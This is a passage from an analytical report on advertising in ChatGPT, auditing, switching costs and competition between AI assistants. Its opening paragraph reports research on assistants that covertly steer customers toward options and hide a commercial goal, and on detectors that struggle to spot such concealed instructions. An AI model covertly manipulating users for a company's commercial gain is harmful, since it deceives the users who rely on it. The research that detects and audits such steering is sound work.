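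Enforcing any of these laws also requires someone to detect the steering, and a single conversation is poor evidence. Jiang and colleagues trained software to recognize replies that exploited a customer's situation. Among replies that pushed an option, its accuracy was 79% from the reply alone and 83% when it could also read the customer's message. The best ready-made AI judge reached 62%. But recognizing pressure doesn't show whether anyone ordered it, because models sometimes push an option without being told to. When the assistant had orders to hide its goal, software trained only on open sales pitches did little better than chance at identifying replies that came from an instruction. Training it on several styles of concealment helped a lot, but an auditor can't be sure those include the style a company uses.

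Auditors could learn more by comparing many answers. They could check whether ChatGPT recommends or cites its advertisers more often than other companies, but even a large difference would prove little on its own, because well-known brands advertise heavily and also appear in unbiased recommendations. Answers saved before ads reached a country would allow a better test. Auditors could use them to see whether companies gained more mentions after they started advertising than similar companies that didn't advertise.

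Small effects would still be hard to find. If steering raised a hotel's chance of being recommended from 20% to 35%, about 135 answers from before the change and 135 from after would usually be enough to detect it. A rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 of each, and OpenAI might have replaced the model in the meantime. Two extra recommendations per hundred answers could be worth a lot to a hotel chain, but no single user would notice them.

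Inspectors with access to the company could avoid most of this guesswork by reading the system prompts and checking whether advertising revenue is among the measures that affect training and the choice of model. For assistants on other businesses' websites, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the hosting platforms should require each business to register its commercial goals. An inspector could then look up whether an assistant had been told to push the voucher.

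## Whether dissatisfied users can switch

Users who notice steering, or who dislike an ad or a new limit, can leave the assistant or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in his 1970 book on how people react when firms and organizations decline. In *Exit and voice*, Hirschman (2008) defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. Some users did both when they cancelled ChatGPT over the loss of GPT-4o and announced it online.

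### Leaving and complaining

Leaving a product works best as a form of pressure when a good alternative exists, switching is easy and the company needs the lost customer's money. It takes no organizing, since each customer can stop paying on their own. But a company that loses 2% of its subscribers can't tell from the cancellations whether they left because of ads, the price or a rival's better model. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, a commentary on Hirschman's ideas, describes leaving ("exit") as an ambiguous signal and complaining ("voice") as one rich in information.

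Complaining, which Hirschman calls "voice", works best when customers care enough to make an effort, can reach someone with influence, and might really leave if ignored. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he recalls having assumed that complaining takes time, effort and perhaps money, while leaving usually takes none of these. On that assumption, most people with a decent alternative will leave without saying why.

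More competition could therefore lead to fewer complaints. It could also lead to more, because companies have more reason to listen to customers who might leave. In *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, Beard, Macher and Mayo conclude that theory alone doesn't settle which will happen. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (2017), Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman present a model in which customers are more likely to complain in concentrated markets, where a few firms dominate. They tested the model on tweets to major US airlines and found that people tweeted more when service got worse.

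Competition can make a service worse if the most demanding customers leave first. According to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, Hirschman concluded that Nigeria's railways performed so poorly despite competition from trucks because the businesses most likely to complain had quickly moved their cargo to trucks. The government subsidized the railways, so their managers didn't much mind the lost revenue.

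OpenAI is in a somewhat similar position, because investors cover its losses and a free user who leaves may save it money. The people most likely to test whether an assistant steers users, publish screenshots or organize a protest are probably also among the quickest to try a rival. If 1% of users left and they had been writing a third of the complaints, the company would face much less criticism while keeping nearly all of its users.

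According to Washington Monthly, Hirschman thought the managers of a "lazy monopoly" might want to give their critics a way out. ChatGPT's ad-free paid plans may do this, whether or not OpenAI intends it. But users who leave can still complain online, and a boycott deliberately combines leaving with complaining.

### What it costs to leave

In simplified form, a person gains by switching to another assistant if

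(d + q) × T > S,

where d is what it is worth to them each month to escape the old assistant's ads or other monetization, q is how much better the new assistant is in other ways (negative if it is worse), T is the number of months they expect to use it, and S is the one-off cost of moving. Suppose someone would pay $3 a month to avoid the ads, thinks the rival is $1 a month worse in other respects, and expects to use it for two years. Switching is worth $48 to them, so they should move if it costs less than that in time and trouble. Hardly anyone would work this out, but the formula shows why a company can get away with more as S, the switching cost, rises.

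Stored information is the barrier to switching most specific to assistants. ChatGPT can store that a user is vegetarian, has a bad knee and is halfway through a job search, while a new assistant has none of this information. Moore (2026), in *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, argues that an assistant that has more information about people gives them better results, so they use it more and tell it more. Moore is a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and investors like products that customers find hard to leave, but the argument is plausible.

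Custom settings are easy to move, since most are a few paragraphs of text that a user can copy. Connected apps are harder to move. In February 2026, ChatGPT's directory had 220 apps and Claude's had about 210 connections to other services, but Moore found only 41 in both. Most of those were common work tools such as Gmail and Slack. Someone who used ChatGPT to order groceries or look for flights would have found almost nothing equivalent in Claude.

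Habit can also keep users from switching. PYMNTS's *The Battle for AI Isn’t About Models. It’s About Habits* compares using assistants to shopping, where people have one regular store and a few others for particular things. For most people, the regular assistant is ChatGPT. Someone who opens it without thinking may never compare it with others.

Phone makers and browser companies influence which assistant people use by deciding which one is built in. Among people who used dedicated AI platforms, 73% of those with Android phones had used Gemini, compared with 49% of iPhone users, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*. PYMNTS attributes the gap mainly to default placement, though Android users may also rely more on Google's other services. Google has added Gemini to its Chrome browser and can connect it to a person's email, photos and searches. This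 makes it easy for ChatGPT users to switch to Gemini, but hard to switch away from it later.

At work, the employer usually chooses the assistant and controls the account, so an employee who dislikes it may be unable to switch and may lose the stored chats when changing jobs. Employers can negotiate contracts, which gives them more influence than any individual user has. But they have little reason to use it on behalf of free users, since business plans have no ads.

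Rivals have an interest in making it easier to switch. Anthropic released a tool for importing memories into Claude around the time many people were leaving ChatGPT in early 2026. Memories are fairly easy to move because they are mostly short pieces of text, which the old assistant can write out and the user can paste into the new one. Years of chats are harder to use in a new assistant, even when a company lets people download them. European data protection law gives people a right to move the personal data they have provided from one company to another, but it doesn't clearly cover what the first company has inferred about them.

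Built In's *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* argues that switching is getting easier, and mentions social media posts from that period that "read like moving checklists". Users could evidently switch, but doing so still took some work.

### Using several assistants at once

Many people avoid most of the trouble of switching by adding a second assistant and keeping the first. For most of 2025, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another big provider, according to Andreessen Horowitz. By January 2026, about 20% of those who used ChatGPT on the web in a given week also used Gemini, Moore reports. The two measures differ slightly, but they suggest a substantial increase.

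Paying for two assistants is common in some groups and rare in others. YipitData's *37.8% of Google Paid AI Subscribers Also Paid a Rival* reports that in the first half of 2026, 24.5% of Google's AI subscribers also paid for Claude and 19.3% for ChatGPT. Of the ChatGPT subscribers YipitData followed from December 2025, fewer than 6% were also paying for Claude at the start. YipitData also found that only 5.2% of more than 104,000 AI subscribers had three or more tools, excluding customers of Poe, a service that offers many models.

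A second subscription makes leaving much easier, because the person has already learned to use the alternative. Of the 2,439 people who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude in December, 24.7% were paying only for Claude six months later and 5.0% only for ChatGPT. These people had already decided that ChatGPT alone wasn't enough, so they aren't representative of its other subscribers. Their receipts also don't show whether they made their choice because of ads, politics or programming tools.

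People who use two assistants can also switch for only some of their questions, which wouldn't show up in a count of users. Someone might keep asking ChatGPT for recipes but take questions about a mortgage to an assistant without ads. OpenAI would still count that person as a weekly user, but would lose a conversation that advertisers might pay a lot to appear beside.

### What rivals offer

To switch, a dissatisfied user needs a rival that behaves differently, preferably one they already know of. The table combines the companies' advertising practices with data from Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots*, based on a survey from February 17 to 23, 2026.

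| Assistant | US adults who ever use it | Advertising |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | Ads on the Free and Go plans |
| Gemini | 24% | Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in the app |
| Copilot | 17% | Microsoft places ads below answers |
| Meta AI | 14% | Meta may use conversations to choose ads on its other services |
| Claude | 6% | Anthropic promises no ads |

Perplexity, an AI search company, began testing ads in 2024 and has since retreated from them in favour of subscriptions. It had less potential ad revenue to give up than OpenAI because its audience was much smaller.

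In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic promises that users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers. The company argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would give it a reason to maximize the time people spend with Claude, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also warns that companies tend to expand advertising once they depend on the revenue.

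Anthropic's promise may not be permanent, since the company says it will be open about its reasons if it needs to revisit its approach. The promise also doesn't mention commissions on the purchases and bookings that Anthropic wants Claude to handle for users who ask. And Anthropic benefits from the contrast with OpenAI, since it earns its money from businesses and subscribers.

Anthropic used the contrast in a Super Bowl campaign the day before OpenAI started showing ads. Its commercials showed assistants interrupting personal advice to pitch products, which OpenAI had promised ChatGPT would not do. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* reports that mocking ChatGPT's ads generated positive sentiment. Rivals therefore have a financial reason to publicize a practice that people might not have noticed or minded, and to exaggerate it. Rivals can't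 easily expose hidden steering, though, because they have no more access to another company's instructions than users do.

An ad-free rival makes the threat to leave credible because users would gain by switching. If the rival introduces equally annoying ads, d in the formula falls to zero, and the person in the example would be $24 worse off after switching, even if moving cost nothing. Expecting ads also weakens the threat. If that person thinks the rival will add them after a year, the benefit of switching drops from $48 to $12, so a small switching cost is enough to keep them from leaving.

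Google's decision about ads probably matters more to free users than Anthropic's, because Gemini has a large audience and a rich owner, and it comes with many phones. But Google's having no current plans for ads in Gemini is weaker than a promise never to have them, and it already sells ads in its AI search products. If it adds them to Gemini, the two most widely used assistants in the United States will both have ads, and people may come to see that as normal.

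Taking in everyone who dislikes ads would also be expensive for Anthropic. If each free user cost Anthropic about $8 a year, the rough figure calculated earlier for OpenAI, 100 million new ones would cost about $200 million a quarter. That would have increased Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 by about a third. Anthropic would have a strong reason to persuade many of these users to pay, or to limit how much they could use Claude. An ad-free rival is probably a better option for people who can afford a subscription than for those who can't.

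### The uninstalls of February 2026

On February 28, 2026, 19 days after ads reached ChatGPT, OpenAI announced an agreement with the US Defense Department, also called the Department of War. Anthropic had just refused one. That day, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT nearly four times as often as the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis for the app-data company Sensor Tower. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US App Store, which Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) linked to anger over OpenAI's $200 million contract.

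The percentage probably makes the loss sound larger than it was, because few people delete the app on an ordinary day. Uninstalls averaged about three times their usual level over the four days to March 3, or roughly eight extra days' worth of normal uninstalls. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but people may use it less at weekends anyway, and Lee puts the number only 2% below the previous week's. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and people who deleted it could still use ChatGPT in a browser.

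It is very hard to tell how much the ads contributed. The QuitGPT boycott began in early February, before the Pentagon agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*. Appeals to join it mentioned the ads, but also OpenAI's finances and a political donation by its president, Greg Brockman. According to EMARKETER, Claude's subscriptions rose most steeply from late January through February, when Anthropic was advertising heavily, gaining attention from its dispute with the Pentagon and attracting customers with new features. Comparing countries doesn't help much either, because OpenAI was showing ads only in the United States, where people also had the most reason to care about an agreement with the US military.

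Some details suggest that ads weren't the main cause. Uninstalls jumped on the day of the Pentagon announcement. Over the previous 30 days, which included the launch of ads, the average daily change was only 9%. That average could hide a smaller jump, and few people had seen an ad by then. The boycott's organizers also asked people to cancel ChatGPT Plus, which has no ads. They claimed 700,000 pledges, which nobody has verified. If every pledge had led to a cancellation, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year, or 1.3% of its 2025 revenue.

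Still, ads may have made people readier to leave once they had another reason. Someone who had put up with the ads and then left after reading about the Pentagon might honestly have named only the Pentagon as the cause. Estimates of how people behave right after seeing an ad don't settle this. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports that 65% of ChatGPT users keep chatting after an ad appears, but people end conversations for many reasons, and the article doesn't compare these conversations with ones that had no ads.

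ChatGPT was already losing ground to rivals well before the boycott. Fortune (2026) reports that its share of the app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* also says the decline began before the boycott, and calls the boycott's effect on OpenAI's business a "rounding error".

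ChatGPT's losses don't seem to have lasted. The research company Graphite estimates that ChatGPT sessions were roughly flat from July 2025 through June 2026, then rose to a record 61 billion in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). The flat period began seven months before the ads did, so the ads can't have caused it, though they may have prolonged it. Growth resumed as OpenAI was expanding ads to dozens more countries.

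It is also not unusual for people to return after leaving in anger. YipitData found that 49.2% of customers who cancelled YouTube TV during a channel blackout later reactivated it. But those customers got their channels back, whereas OpenAI's critics were objecting to a continuing agreement.

Claude kept more of the users it gained. In three surveys of American adults in March and April, the research group Epoch AI estimated that 3.0%, then 4.4%, then 4.3% had used Claude in the past week. Claude had 75% more paying customers in June than in January, according to card data in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). Claude could keep its new users without ChatGPT shrinking because the market was growing and many people used both.

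### Competition or lock-in

On an optimistic reading, competition protects users because people won't confide in an assistant they distrust. Exploiting them would drive them to a rival, which would hurt a company that wants to sell subscriptions and agents for years. Altman postponed the advertising work in December 2025 out of fear of Gemini. ChatGPT's falling share also shows that an early lead doesn't prevent rivals from growing.

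The writer Cory Doctorow is more pessimistic about online platforms, whose decline he calls "enshittification". He says a company first treats users well to attract them. Once they find it hard to leave, it exploits them to benefit business customers such as advertisers, and later exploits the business customers too. Doctorow argues that this isn't inevitable, because competition, regulation, technical workarounds such as ad blockers, and employees who refuse to cooperate can all restrain a company. In his view, platforms get worse when these restraints weaken.

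ChatGPT's history fits the beginning of this account, since OpenAI built a huge audience without ads and then sold advertisers access to it. But many of Doctorow's examples are social networks, where people stay because their friends do. Someone who leaves ChatGPT doesn't have to persuade anyone else to switch too. Lock-in depends much more on memories, connected apps and habit. These ties are weaker for now, but they could strengthen as people let agents manage their email, bills and shopping. Moore thinks the market may come to resemble the phone market, where two companies with separate collections of apps dominate.

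We can't tell from market share which of these readings is right, partly because the share depends on what is counted. Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) gives ChatGPT 46.4% of users in June 2026, and Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives it 56.6% of web visits in October. Graphite gives it more than 81% of all web and app sessions in September. The estimates cover different groups of services, but they suggest that many people try other assistants and still open ChatGPT far more often. ChatGPT's share can also fall without people leaving. It gained 500 million weekly users in the year to early 2026, while its share of the app market was dropping.

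So far, competition seems to limit poor quality and high prices better than it limits advertising. Users switch when a rival releases a better model, and they readily cancel subscriptions they think are too expensive. But ChatGPT's use grew as its ads spread, and only a small share of the public used the assistant with the firmest promise against ads. This could change if the ads become much more intrusive, since they have given users only a mild reason to leave.

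The case that competition limits monetization would be stronger if users in each country switched to ad-free assistants soon after ads arrived or increased there, and stayed with them, and OpenAI then cut back on ads. It would also be stronger if rivals kept their promises after gaining large free audiences of their own. The case that users are locked in would be stronger if companies made memories harder to export, if rivals introduced ads soon after the leader did, or if long-standing users saw more ads than newcomers who were equally valuable to advertisers.

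Releasing a good import tool would be a more direct test. Switching would suddenly become easier for people with years of stored memories, but hardly any easier for people with none. If departures then rose mainly in the first group, many of those users must have been staying because leaving was too much trouble.
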